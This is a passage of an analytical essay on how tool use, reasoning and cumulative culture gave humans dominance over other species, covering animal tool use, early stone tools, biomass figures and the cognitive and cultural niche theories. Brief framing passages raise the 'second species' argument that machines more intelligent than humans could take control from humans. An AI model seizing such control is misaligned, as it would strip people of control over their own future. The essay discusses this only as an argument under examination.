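# Human dominance through tools and intelligence, and whether AI could end it

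## Human tool use and human dominance

Humans control more of the Earth's land, and more of its other species, than any other animal does. The usual explanation is that humans are unusually intelligent and make unusually extensive use of tools. Many animals use tools, a few make them, and relatives of ours were chipping stone about three million years before *Homo sapiens* existed. The shortest version of the explanation, that *Homo sapiens* is the only tool-using intelligent species, is therefore literally false. But it is partly right, and any theory of how humans became dominant has to start from the part that is right.

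Dominance is a species' ability to control how land, resources and other species are used, whatever those other species would do if left alone. It doesn't imply that the species deserves this control or that anyone planned it. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many different situations by learning and reasoning, so it is a matter of degree.

Many writers on AI argue that if intelligence put humans in control of other animals, then machines more intelligent than humans could end up in control of humans. The strength of this analogy depends on what secured human dominance and on whether AI systems have it or could acquire it.

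### Tool use among other animals

Tool use means handling an external object to act on something else, or on one's own body, in order to reach a goal. Toolmaking means changing an object so that it works better as a tool. A chimpanzee uses a tool when it cracks a nut with a stone it found, and makes one when it strips the leaves from a twig to poke into a termite mound.

For a while anthropologists distinguished humans from other animals by toolmaking rather than tool use. In *Man the Tool-Maker* (1949), Kenneth Oakley, of the natural history branch of the British Museum, argued that an ape might pick up a stick, but only humans regularly made tools. In late 1960 Jane Goodall, at the start of her fieldwork at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, watched chimpanzees push stems into termite mounds and eat the insects that clung to them. Some made tools by stripping the leaves off twigs. Louis Leakey,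 the palaeoanthropologist who had sent her there, responded that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man, or count chimpanzees as human.

Biologists have kept redefining tools ever since. *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. Goodall's own definition included any external object used as an extension of the mouth, beak, hand or claw to reach an immediate goal. Benjamin Beck's stricter definition required that the object be unattached, that the animal hold or carry it and point it the right way, and that the use change the form, position or condition of something, possibly the user's own body. Robert Shumaker and colleagues later included attached objects that an animal can still manipulate, such as a branch on a living tree. Robert St. Amant and Thomas Horton added objects that give the user information, which would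 include a stick pushed into a pool to find its depth.

These choices determine which species count as tool users. Biologists still disagree about whether building a nest is tool use, but every definition in use includes some species besides humans. Hurwitz and colleagues estimate that under one percent of the Earth's species use tools. They list crows, parrots, many primates, elephants, otters and dolphins, which span very distant branches of the animal kingdom. *Island of the tool users* (Cooperrider, 2026), an interview with the cognitive biologist Alice Auersperg, adds digger wasps, which close their burrows with stones.

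Tool use alone is not good evidence of intelligence, since nobody supposes that wasps came to use tools by thinking. Researchers separate stereotyped tool use, which an animal inherits and performs the same way every time, from flexible tool use, which it adjusts to the task. The standard example of the stereotyped kind is the antlion, an insect larva that digs a pit and throws sand at prey. According to *Robot tool use*, a survey that borrows its categories from animal research, the throwing evolved from the random sand-flicking that antlions use to maintain their pits. Chimpanzees use tools flexibly when they fish for termites, adjusting the stick as they go. Flexible tool use appears on far fewer branches of the animal family tree, and it seems to need a certain level of cognitive processing, as *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* notes. A theory that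 connects tools with intelligence can therefore use only the flexible cases as evidence.

The New Caledonian crow is the best tool user outside the primates. These crows regularly make and use many types of tools, choose one to suit the job, and can invent a new design when they need it. University of Oxford's *Animal Tool Use*, a page by a research group that works on the species, ranks humans first among tool users and chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows joint second. The tie is odd because humans and chimpanzees diverged about 6 million years ago, while humans and birds diverged about 310 million years ago. Skilled tool making has therefore evolved at least twice, including in an animal without hands.

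Archaeologists trace early humans mainly by their stone flakes, the sharp chips that come off a larger stone when something strikes it. But wild capuchin monkeys knock off flakes by accident while pounding, and these broadly resemble the earliest widespread type of human stone tool. Long-tailed macaques, which use stone tools along coasts, also leave flakes that do not differ significantly from those in early human assemblages. Hurwitz and colleagues conclude that one can no longer assume early hominins made all their flakes on purpose. They also report that captive orangutans and bonobos have used cutting tools, but nobody has recorded a wild nonhuman primate making a sharp edge and then cutting with it.

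In January 2026, a cow named Veronika joined the list of animals known to use tools. She is a 13-year-old Swiss Brown and a family pet in Nötsch, a village in southern Austria. Her owner noticed more than ten years ago that she picked up sticks to scratch herself, and a phone video eventually reached Auersperg at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna. Auersperg doubted the video because, she told DW (*Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself*, 2026), such a clip could be a deepfake or the result of heavy training. She and her colleague Antonio Osuna-Mascaró visited Veronika, who started scratching herself as soon as they put a stick in front of her.

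Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow* is the university's own account of the simple experiment that followed. Osuna-Mascaró laid a deck brush flat on the ground in front of the cow, randomizing each time whether the bristles pointed left or right. He recorded which end she used and which part of her body she scratched. Because the direction was random, a cow that simply took the nearer end would show no link between the end she used and the body part she scratched.

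Veronika, a cow that scratches herself with a brush, used the bristled end about 2.5 times as often as the handle over 70 trials. She scratched the thick skin of her back and rump with long sweeps of the bristles, and soft skin, such as her udder, navel flap and belly, with short, careful pushes of the handle. The researchers at first thought she was using the handle by mistake. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reported that she scratched only the rear half of her body, which she would otherwise have had trouble reaching.

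Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg call this multi-purpose tool use, meaning that the animal uses different features of one object for different jobs. Previously, the only solid evidence of it in nonhuman animals came from chimpanzees. Christian Nawroth, a farm animal cognition specialist who wasn't involved in the work, found it very convincing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*. The result for Veronika looks secure, but a broader claim about cattle would rest on a single animal with a long life, years of practice and an owner who kept her supplied with sticks and rakes. The researchers suspect that the capacity is common but rarely seen because few animals live in the right conditions. There are also anecdotes of tool use in goats and water buffalo.

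People have kept cattle for at least 10,000 years without documenting this behaviour, so the list of tool-using species partly reflects where biologists have looked, and it will probably grow. People also decide where nearly all of the world's around 1.5 billion cattle live, what they eat and when they die, and that dominance would not change if many of the animals could handle a broom as well as Veronika does.

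### Tool making before *Homo sapiens*

Hominins are the members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species, but there were many others, and they account for much of the history of technology.

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in the west of Kenya's Turkana basin, and date to about 3.3 million years ago. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, describes sharp flakes more than 10 centimetres long and stones for pounding among them. Some doubt about the site remains, and Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, cite its age with a reservation. The next oldest site, Nyayanga, also in Kenya, is better established. Its tools date to about 2.9 million years ago and belong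 to the Oldowan, a tradition in which the maker holds a core in one hand and strikes sharp flakes off it with a hammerstone. The makers selected their stone carefully, and Finestone, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers*, traced some of it to distant sources.

Braun and colleagues reported a newer site in November 2025. Namorotukunan, in the northeast of the Turkana basin, has tools in three layers, dated to 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years ago. The region became drier and its climate less steady over that time, while the technique stayed much the same. The site also helps with the problem that the monkeys raised, because butchery marks on its bones show that somebody used the tools' edges.

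The toolkit at Namorotukunan looked the same at the end of 300,000 years as at the beginning, and that span is roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, published in December 2025, found that African hominins made stone tools without a clear break from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The gaps in the record may come from the limits of dating methods. If so, toolmaking continued throughout the period and changed very slowly, rather than repeatedly dying out and starting again.

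Tool use almost certainly began before the Lomekwi tools were made. Key statistically estimated, from the spacing of known early sites, that hominins began deliberately flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago. He warns that the dates of the sites are too uncertain to justify the precision of his figures. Before that, hominins may have cut with naturally sharp stones or splinters of bone, which are hard to recognise as tools when excavated. Wooden tools rarely survive because wood rots. The oldest surviving plant-based tools are only about 430,000 years old, so if hominins used sticks for several million years before then, no physical evidence of it remains.

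Nobody knows for certain who made the Lomekwi tools. Candidates include *Kenyanthropus platyops*, a flat-faced hominin from the same area, and *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the Lucy skeleton. Both lived before the genus *Homo*, whose fossil record begins between 2 and 3 million years ago. The only hominins known from 3.3 million years ago had brains no bigger than those of living African apes, which *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* notes in arguing for comparisons with chimpanzees. If the tools really are 3.3 million years old, hominins were flaking stone well before the large human brain evolved.

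The Oldowan has more possible makers, since up to 15 hominin species overlapped with it in time. Early *Homo* is the leading candidate, but teeth from *Paranthropus*, a side branch with huge teeth and heavy jaws, were found with the tools at Nyayanga. Earlier, when a *Paranthropus* skull was found next to stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, some researchers thought *Paranthropus* had made them, then reconsidered after *Homo habilis* was found at a site nearby. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*, from August 2026, describes the question as still unresolved, but notes that *Paranthropus* fossils are found with stone artefacts more often than *Homo* fossils are. *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* seems right to caution that bones and tools in one layer show only that both ended up there within the same span of time.

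Hand anatomy is a second line of evidence. According to Key, gripping a hammerstone or a flake requires a thumb muscle that bends the tip forcefully. Chimpanzees lack this muscle, but the thumb bones of *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Paranthropus boisei* both have its attachment site. Still, anatomists studying similar fossils have reached opposite conclusions about how well these species could have made tools. The hand fossils therefore show that several hominins probably could make tools, but not which of them did.

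Later makers are easier to identify. Researchers nearly always attribute the first hand-axes, made about 1.8 million years ago, to *Homo erectus*. Hominins also carried tools a long way. SciTechDaily's *1.9-Million-Year-Old Site Rewrites the Story of Humanity’s First Migration* reports that researchers have redated 'Ubeidiya, a site in the Jordan Valley with early hand-axes, to at least 1.9 million years ago. Stone tools on Sulawesi, in Indonesia, may be as old as 1.48 million years, and those on Flores, further south, are just over a million years old. Hominins had to cross deep water to reach either island, and probably did so by accident.

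Other human species were alive until quite recently. The last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java a little over 100,000 years ago, and *Homo luzonensis*, a small species from the Philippines, was alive about 67,000 years ago, according to *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)*. The small *Homo floresiensis* survived on Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago, according to *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* reports genetic traces of Denisovans, Neanderthal relatives known largely from DNA, in layers of a Siberian cave from about 80,000 to 50,000 years ago. Neanderthals were the last to disappear, probably between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes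 the reasons as still unclear.

*Homo sapiens* has been the only hominin for about 40,000 years. A small population of another hominin may have survived later, since the most recent fossil found is rarely from the last individual that lived. Our species has had sole possession of stone technology for little more than one percent of the time it has existed.

### How much humans control

No single number measures dominance. The usual candidates measure different things, and several of them would put some other organism on top.

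Humans can live in nearly every ecosystem on land, which Braun and colleagues credit to biology and technology working together. That range is extraordinary for a large tropical primate. It is good evidence of adaptability but weaker evidence of control, since brown rats live on every continent except Antarctica and got to most places by following people.

Headcount has a similar weakness. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) gives estimates of about 2 million people 70,000 years ago, 4.4 million at the start of farming some 10,000 years ago, 990 million around the industrial revolution, and 8 billion now. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* also notes that the population had passed 8 billion by 2023. The growth shows how much food people have learned to get from the land. But honey bees have done better by this measure, even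 though people own their hives. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* assumes about 100 million beehives with 30,000 bees each, which comes to 3 trillion kept bees, or several hundred for every person.

Biologists often compare animals of very different sizes by biomass, the total mass of a group, which is a rough guide to how much of the available food ends up in those animals' bodies. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), from a team led by Lior Greenspoon at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, gives the most complete history for mammals. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals, on land and at sea, now weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute. The wild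 share of all mammal mass fell from about half to about 5 percent in 170 years.

The 5 percent includes whales, so it overstates the share of wild mammals on land. In an earlier count, the Weizmann Institute found six pounds of wild land mammal per person. For 8 billion people, that is a little over 20 million tonnes, or about one fiftieth of the mass of humans and livestock.

Specialists dispute these estimates. Researchers led by Santini extrapolated from local population densities and put the mass of just 158 wild species at 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85 percent of this mass came from ten species, and that the method implied far more animals than most experts believe exist. Estimates for livestock differ too. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, gives shares of total vertebrate mass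 for 2015 that imply about 1,400 million tonnes of domesticated animals, more than the Weizmann team finds for livestock and people combined. Errors of this size matter to conservation biologists, but they do not change the overall comparison, because even the 55 million tonnes that Greenspoon's team rejects is only a twentieth of the mass of people and their animals.

Farming increased the mass of mammals that the land supports, and nearly all of the increase was in a few species that people own. According to Our World in Data, land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild, and around 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. The total now is many times larger, so people and cows did not replace wild mammals one for one.

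Mass is also an imperfect measure of dominance, because humans are only middling by weight. Insects, spiders and other land arthropods together weigh about as much as humans and livestock, marine arthropods roughly ten times as much, and soil microbes about a hundred times as much. The mammal figures do show that food and land that used to support thousands of wild species now support people and the animals they chose to raise.

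A newer measure of animal movement multiplies mass by distance travelled. Arctic terns fly from pole to pole every year, farther than any other animal, but 2 million birds of 100 grams each total only about 16 million tonne-kilometres. Grey wolves total about twice that. The great Serengeti migration of wildebeest, zebras and gazelles totals around 20 times as much as the wolves, about the same as the world's football fans travelling to a World Cup. Everyday human movement is far greater than any of these, and the paper's title gives the main finding, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. The measure gives some indication of the energy that people have at their disposal, but like headcount, it doesn't show who makes the decisions.

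Land use comes closest to dominance as defined above. According to *Circling the drain*, people have altered about 70 percent of the land surface that plants could occupy, and the mass of vegetation on land has fallen by about half since farming began. Livestock production takes up more than a quarter of the world's land. In these places, people's actions have changed the outcome from what the resident species would have produced. Domestication is the extreme case, since farmers choose which animals breed and with which mates.

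Human dominance is very broad, but humans can influence things without controlling them. A farmer who clears a forest for pasture decides how the land is used, but probably never decides anything about the beetles that lived there. Much of human impact is unplanned in this way, and some of it, such as climate change, is proving hard for anyone to control. The COVID-19 pandemic also showed that some organisms still spread through human populations against everyone's wishes.

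### What survives of the claim

Chimpanzees and crows make and use tools, so it is wrong to call humans "the only tool-using intelligent species". No wild animal alive today strikes sharp edges from stone and cuts with them, but other hominins did in the past. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals in varied situations by learning and reasoning, it is not unique to humans either, since a crow that designs a new tool has some of it.

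Dependence on tools is a better candidate. Hurwitz and colleagues single out people's constant toolmaking and their reliance on tools to survive. Chimpanzees without sticks would eat fewer termites, but humans without any tools, including fire, would die in most of the places where people now live.

Key's review explains how such dependence could build up. If some individuals in a population get more food by using sharp flakes, those with hands slightly better suited to the job benefit most and leave more offspring. Later generations then have better hands, get more out of flakes, and depend on them more. Teeth may have changed through a similar process. Experiments by Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman showed that slicing and pounding food with stone tools greatly reduces the chewing it needs. Once tools did part of this work, large teeth and jaw muscles were less necessary, and a lineage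 that had lost them could not easily go back to unprocessed food. Much of this is reconstruction, and Key acknowledges that in some cases no one can yet tell whether the tool or the anatomy came first. The broad result is that humans today have small faces and long, strong thumbs.

The other difference is scale. Other species use tools, but no other living species has technology on anything like the human scale. People use tools to make tools, and they combine them into systems, such as irrigation, shipping or a power grid, that no individual could build or fully understand. Researchers still disagree about whether any animal improves its techniques from one generation to the next, but nobody has proposed that animals have anything comparable to a power grid.

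Tools may well have been necessary for human dominance, but they were plainly not enough, because for nearly all the time that stone tools have existed, their makers were fairly uncommon animals that dominated nothing. Hominins were making stone tools at Lomekwi by 3.3 million years ago. Waring and colleagues judge that hominins affected the environment no differently from other large primates until they began to scavenge and hunt collectively, somewhat before 2 million years ago. Farming began about 11,500 years ago, in the last half of one percent of the time since the Lomekwi tools, and people and their livestock came to outweigh wild mammals only after the 1850s.

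## The case that reasoning power secured human dominance

Hominins made stone tools for more than three million years before they became dominant, so many researchers look to the thinking behind the tools to explain human dominance. The best-developed theory of this kind is the cognitive niche, which John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 and the psychologist Steven Pinker later expanded. A niche is a species' role in an ecosystem, including how it gets food. According to the theory, humans get food by reasoning about cause and effect, which lets them overcome the defences of plants and animals much faster than those defences can evolve.

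### Fixed defences and improvised attacks

Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, start from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better uneaten. (Fruit is the main exception, since some plants need animals to scatter their seeds.) Prey therefore evolve speed, armour or burrows, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defences. An attacker can evolve a new method only if each small step towards it is useful in itself, because selection won't keep the step otherwise. Both sides change only over generations, so a defence is fixed within one lifetime.

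A person who understands why a burrow protects an animal can block the exits and light a fire at the entrance. Tooby and DeVore call this a "surprise" attack, a series of actions that the prey's ancestors never faced and its defences cannot repel. If the attack fails, the hunter can try something else the same afternoon. Tooby and DeVore argue that this ability opened up thousands of new food species to humans, including buried tubers, animals too quick to catch without an ambush, and plants that are poisonous until processed or cooked.

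Flexible behaviour would not be enough by itself. Most of the endless possible sequences of actions are useless or harmful, so an animal that merely varied its behaviour would waste nearly all its effort. Tooby and DeVore argue that people use mental models of how things work to reject most bad plans before trying them, which leaves far fewer to test by trial and error.

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, describes the human advantage as one of speed, since humans devise attacks in real time and other organisms can respond only in evolutionary time. If that is right, human control should be weakest over the organisms that evolve fastest. Consistent with this, bacteria can evolve resistance to a new antibiotic within years, while no large mammal has evolved a defence against guns.

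### Language and cooperation

Reasoning is one of three parts of Pinker's theory, along with grammatical language and cooperation between unrelated people. He argues that each part makes the others more valuable.

Language lets people use discoveries without repeating the accidents and failures that led to them. It also makes knowledge a good thing to trade, because a fisherman who teaches someone to fish keeps the skill, whereas he loses any fish he gives away. Teaching can take only a few seconds and help the listener a great deal, and favours that take little effort and greatly benefit the recipient allow cooperation between non-relatives to evolve. Cooperation in turn makes language worth having, because nobody gains by informing an enemy, and a discovery is more valuable when the discoverer's relatives and partners can use it too.

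Grammar matters because it lets people say things that nobody has said before. With about ten choices for each word, a speaker can form 10<sup>20</sup> different 20-word sentences. Speakers can therefore report where one particular animal went this morning, or promise a share of the meat to whoever helps catch it.

Pinker's example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. They burn pieces of old termite nest, which give off heavy smoke, at the entrance, then look for smoke rising from the other exits and seal them with dirt. The men spread out with their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. On one hunt, after several empty holes, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could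 hear where the tunnel ran. They dug there and found the armadillo. The hunt combined old knowledge with methods invented on the spot, and one man could not have done it alone.

This sort of skill takes a long time to learn. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers showing that men don't produce as many calories as they eat until age 18, and that their output peaks at 32. If strength and speed were all that mattered, we would expect it to peak earlier.

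### The poisoned arrow

Poisoned arrows are a good test case because they depend heavily on understanding causes. *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa* (Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard, 2026) reports toxic plant compounds on five of ten small quartz arrow tips, about 60,000 years old, from a South African rock shelter. The most likely source is the bulb of *Boophone disticha*, which people in the region call poison bulb. The main compound was also on four poisoned arrowheads collected in the 1770s and in juice from modern bulbs. The chemical match was good for two of the ancient tips, fair for one and weaker for the other two. Before this, the oldest direct evidence of poison on arrows was less than 7,000 years old.

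Recent hunters in the region dry the bulb's milky juice in the sun until it thickens into a gum, then apply it to a small, light arrow. According to *Potential biomarkers for southern African hunter-gatherer arrow poisons*, the arrows of the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, would probably be ineffective against larger animals without poison. The head breaks off and stays under the skin, and the poison enters the blood while the animal runs. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, report that a large antelope such as a kudu can take 12 to 15 hours to succumb. The hunters follow its tracks, sometimes for days, and often kill it with spears. Nobody knows whether hunters 60,000 years ago built their arrows to break the same way, but the stone tips are similar in size and shape.

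An antelope's speed evolved as a defence against predators that have to catch it, but running doesn't help once a poisoned arrowhead is under its skin. The hunter has taken a poison that protects a plant and used it to overcome an animal's defences, and it is hard to see how a predator could evolve that ability by small steps.

Gärdenfors and Lombard rank weapons by the causal thinking they require. A hunter with a thrusting spear feels the blow in his arm. A thrown spear acts at a distance, and a bow also requires its maker to understand that bent wood stores energy. Poison is harder still to understand, because it works hours later, out of sight and without visible force. In 2018 they dated bows to about 65,000 years ago and poisoned arrows to at least 43,000 years ago. The new find nearly closes that gap, so poison no longer looks like a much later step.

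The ranking seems a sensible account of what each weapon demands, but it is weak evidence that better reasoning came first and produced the better weapons, because the weapons are most of the evidence for the reasoning. A poisoned arrow also doesn't show that any one person worked the whole thing out. Some Kalahari hunters make arrow glue from a related bulb, so an early hunter could have discovered the poison by accident and passed on the recipe. That would fit the rival cultural niche theory, which holds that humans succeed by learning from others what no individual could work out.

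### What brains show

Brain size is the most obvious physical evidence for the theory. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives volumes of 391 to 568 millilitres for adult *Australopithecus africanus*, an early hominin from southern Africa. Chimpanzees range from 307 to 461 and gorillas from 372 to 623. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* puts *Homo habilis* and similar species at roughly 500 to 750 millilitres, most *Homo erectus* at 900 to 1,150, and *Homo sapiens* at about 1,350.

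The growth was uneven. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes a series of 233 fossil skulls in which periods of little change alternate with periods of growth, the first of which began 2 million years ago. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew mainly within species, rather than through larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones, and that growth sped up in more recent lineages. We would expect this pattern if reasoning, language and cooperation gradually reinforced one another, but other kinds of gradual selection could also produce it.

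The human brain is about 2 percent of body mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body needs at rest, figures that Klotz (2026) cites in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* to argue against overrating intelligence. Large heads also make birth more dangerous. Brains would hardly have tripled in size unless the benefits outweighed these drawbacks, so the skulls are good evidence that bigger brains were useful to hominins, though not of what they were useful for. One well-known alternative is that primates needed larger brains to keep track of complicated social relationships, and a brain that grew for that reason would leave the same fossils.

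Brain size is a poor guide to reasoning power across species. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that it also has about three times as many neurons, the cells that process information, yet humans control where elephants can live. Within our own lineage, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 millilitres, no larger than a chimpanzee's.

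Dividing an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its size corrects for differences in body size. Humans score highest by a wide margin, at around 7. But capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible, so this measure doesn't track intelligence very well either.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues argue that what matters is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of reasoning and planning. The elephant has 97.5 percent of its neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain with a large role in controlling movement, where they may help control the trunk. Its cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

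| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1 to 4.6 kg | no figure | disputed: 37 billion or about 3 billion |

The pilot whale, a large dolphin, is the main challenge to this view. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, studied ten pilot whale brains. They estimated that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human figure from similar methods. They concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales.

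That estimate now looks doubtful. Mortensen and colleagues counted neurons in small tissue samples under a microscope and scaled up. An earlier study using this method estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) instead ground the tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, so that any sample would be representative, and got 3.2 billion. They think the earlier study went wrong because it counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted only about 200 per pilot whale.

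Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues predict that the pilot whale has about 3 billion cortical neurons, but they based this on related animals and didn't count a pilot whale's neurons themselves. Their minke whale result comes from half of a single brain. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who co-wrote the recount, also developed the theory that the earlier pilot whale count challenges. An independent count of a pilot whale by the newer method would do a lot to settle the matter. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of humans, whose averages also vary, from about 10 to 21 billion.

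Even if the lower whale figures are right, cortical neuron counts would at best rank species by intelligence. Gorillas and orangutans have the highest counts among primates after humans, with about half as many neurons as we have, but they control no more of the world than elephants do. Defenders of the cognitive niche can reply that reasoning brings control only in combination with other traits. Tooby and DeVore say that an animal must be able to carry out the actions it thinks of, which requires dexterous hands. A whale as intelligent as a person still couldn't tie a knot in a vine. Walking upright also helped hominins, because they could carry materials to one place and take the finished product away. Great apes have hands, but they lack grammatical language, and most of them walk on all fours.

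This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Only one living species has the whole combination, and Pinker acknowledges that this rules out the usual statistical comparison of species. He instead proposes checking whether genes that particularly affect intelligence, language or social behaviour show signs that natural selection favoured them in the human lineage. In *Did humans evolve to fill a "cognitive niche"?* (2010), a review for Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne objects that such signs would fit several other theories equally well, including theories that clever people attracted more mates. The convincing experiment would be to move human genes into chimpanzees, or the reverse, and measure the effect on their thinking, but this would be unethical. Coyne still thinks the theory is probably right.

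### The timing objection

Humans became dominant long after their brains grew large, which is evidence against the idea that large brains secured their dominance. *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* dates early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud, in Morocco, to around 315,000 years ago. Their skulls held brains within today's size range, according to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*. The ancestors of most people now living outside Africa left it less than 100,000 years ago, and farming began about 11,500 years ago. People with brains as big as ours therefore lived entirely by foraging for about 96 percent of the time since Jebel Irhoud. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reports that human brains have shrunk somewhat in the last 10,000 years, the period in which human control grew fastest.

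One possible answer is that brains kept changing in ways other than size. The Jebel Irhoud braincases were long and low, while ours are round. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* connects the rounder shape with a larger parietal lobe, a region towards the top and back of the brain. Gärdenfors and Lombard argue that this late enlargement helped people reason about effects distant in space and time, which would explain why bows and poisoned arrows appeared so late.

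A new kind of brain may help to explain the new weapons, and perhaps the spread out of Africa. It is a much less convincing explanation for farming, which people began separately on several continents, long after their ancestors had parted. The ability to farm must already have been widespread by then, so something else determined when people began to farm.

Pinker's theory allows for this, because he expects know-how to build up once people can talk and cooperate. But then the accumulated knowledge explains the timing, and the brain explains only why people could accumulate it. The objection refutes the simple claim that a big enough brain brings dominance. I see nothing in the timing that counts against the weaker claim that humans could not have become dominant without their reasoning ability.

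### Is intelligence good for survival?

David Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, accepts that humans are dominant and that intelligence gives them extraordinary power, but he denies that anyone has shown intelligence to be a good long-term survival strategy. His best-known comparison is with horseshoe crabs, which have nothing resembling general intelligence. They have existed almost unchanged in form for over 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for about 300,000 years.

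Klotz adds that mass extinctions have tended to spare small animals with broad diets rather than clever ones. He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly. He argues that intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, since humans have acquired several ways to destroy themselves, most in the last century.

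The comparison with horseshoe crabs is lopsided because it sets a group of related genera against one species. If one counts all hominins since the split from chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, horseshoe crabs have existed about 75 times as long, rather than 1,500 times. Every living species also has ancestors that were alive 450 million years ago, so horseshoe crabs have really preserved only a body shape. Klotz concedes that he has picked survivors, and the great majority of species that died out had no general intelligence either. Neanderthals would have been a better example for him, since their brains were as large as ours and they still died out.

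Klotz's modest conclusion holds despite these problems. Three hundred thousand years is too short to show that intelligence helps a species last, and he is right that people often assume it does. His stronger suggestion, that intelligence may be harmful to survival overall, depends mainly on how likely humans are to destroy themselves, which we can't learn from the fossil record. Intelligence might also prevent extinctions, for example by letting a species deflect an asteroid. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view, but notes that no species has yet saved itself this way.

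None of this has much to do with dominance. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, but they can't stop a town from building over a beach where they breed. The second species argument, that more intelligent machines could displace humans, depends on intelligence bringing control, but that control wouldn't have to last long on an evolutionary timescale. If machines took over and destroyed themselves a thousand years later, they would have failed by Klotz's standard, but humans would still have lost control of their future.

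## The case that shared knowledge secured human dominance

A hunter can kill with a poisoned arrow without knowing how anyone discovered the poison. The cultural niche theory attributes human success mainly to this kind of borrowed knowledge. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes. But they argue that this isn't enough, because no individual could work out everything needed to survive in even one human habitat. People learn most of it from others. Over generations they build up cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve until nobody could have invented it alone.

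### Franklin and the Netsilik

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, a sea route north of North America. He had a select crew, a large library and food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When the food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and tried to escape on foot. All of them died of starvation and scurvy, and lead from their tinned food may have weakened them.

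The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the same place for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Winter months there average −25 to −35 °C. The Netsilik and their neighbours made clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Women sewed the boots with a waterproof double stitch, using needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in soapstone lamps.

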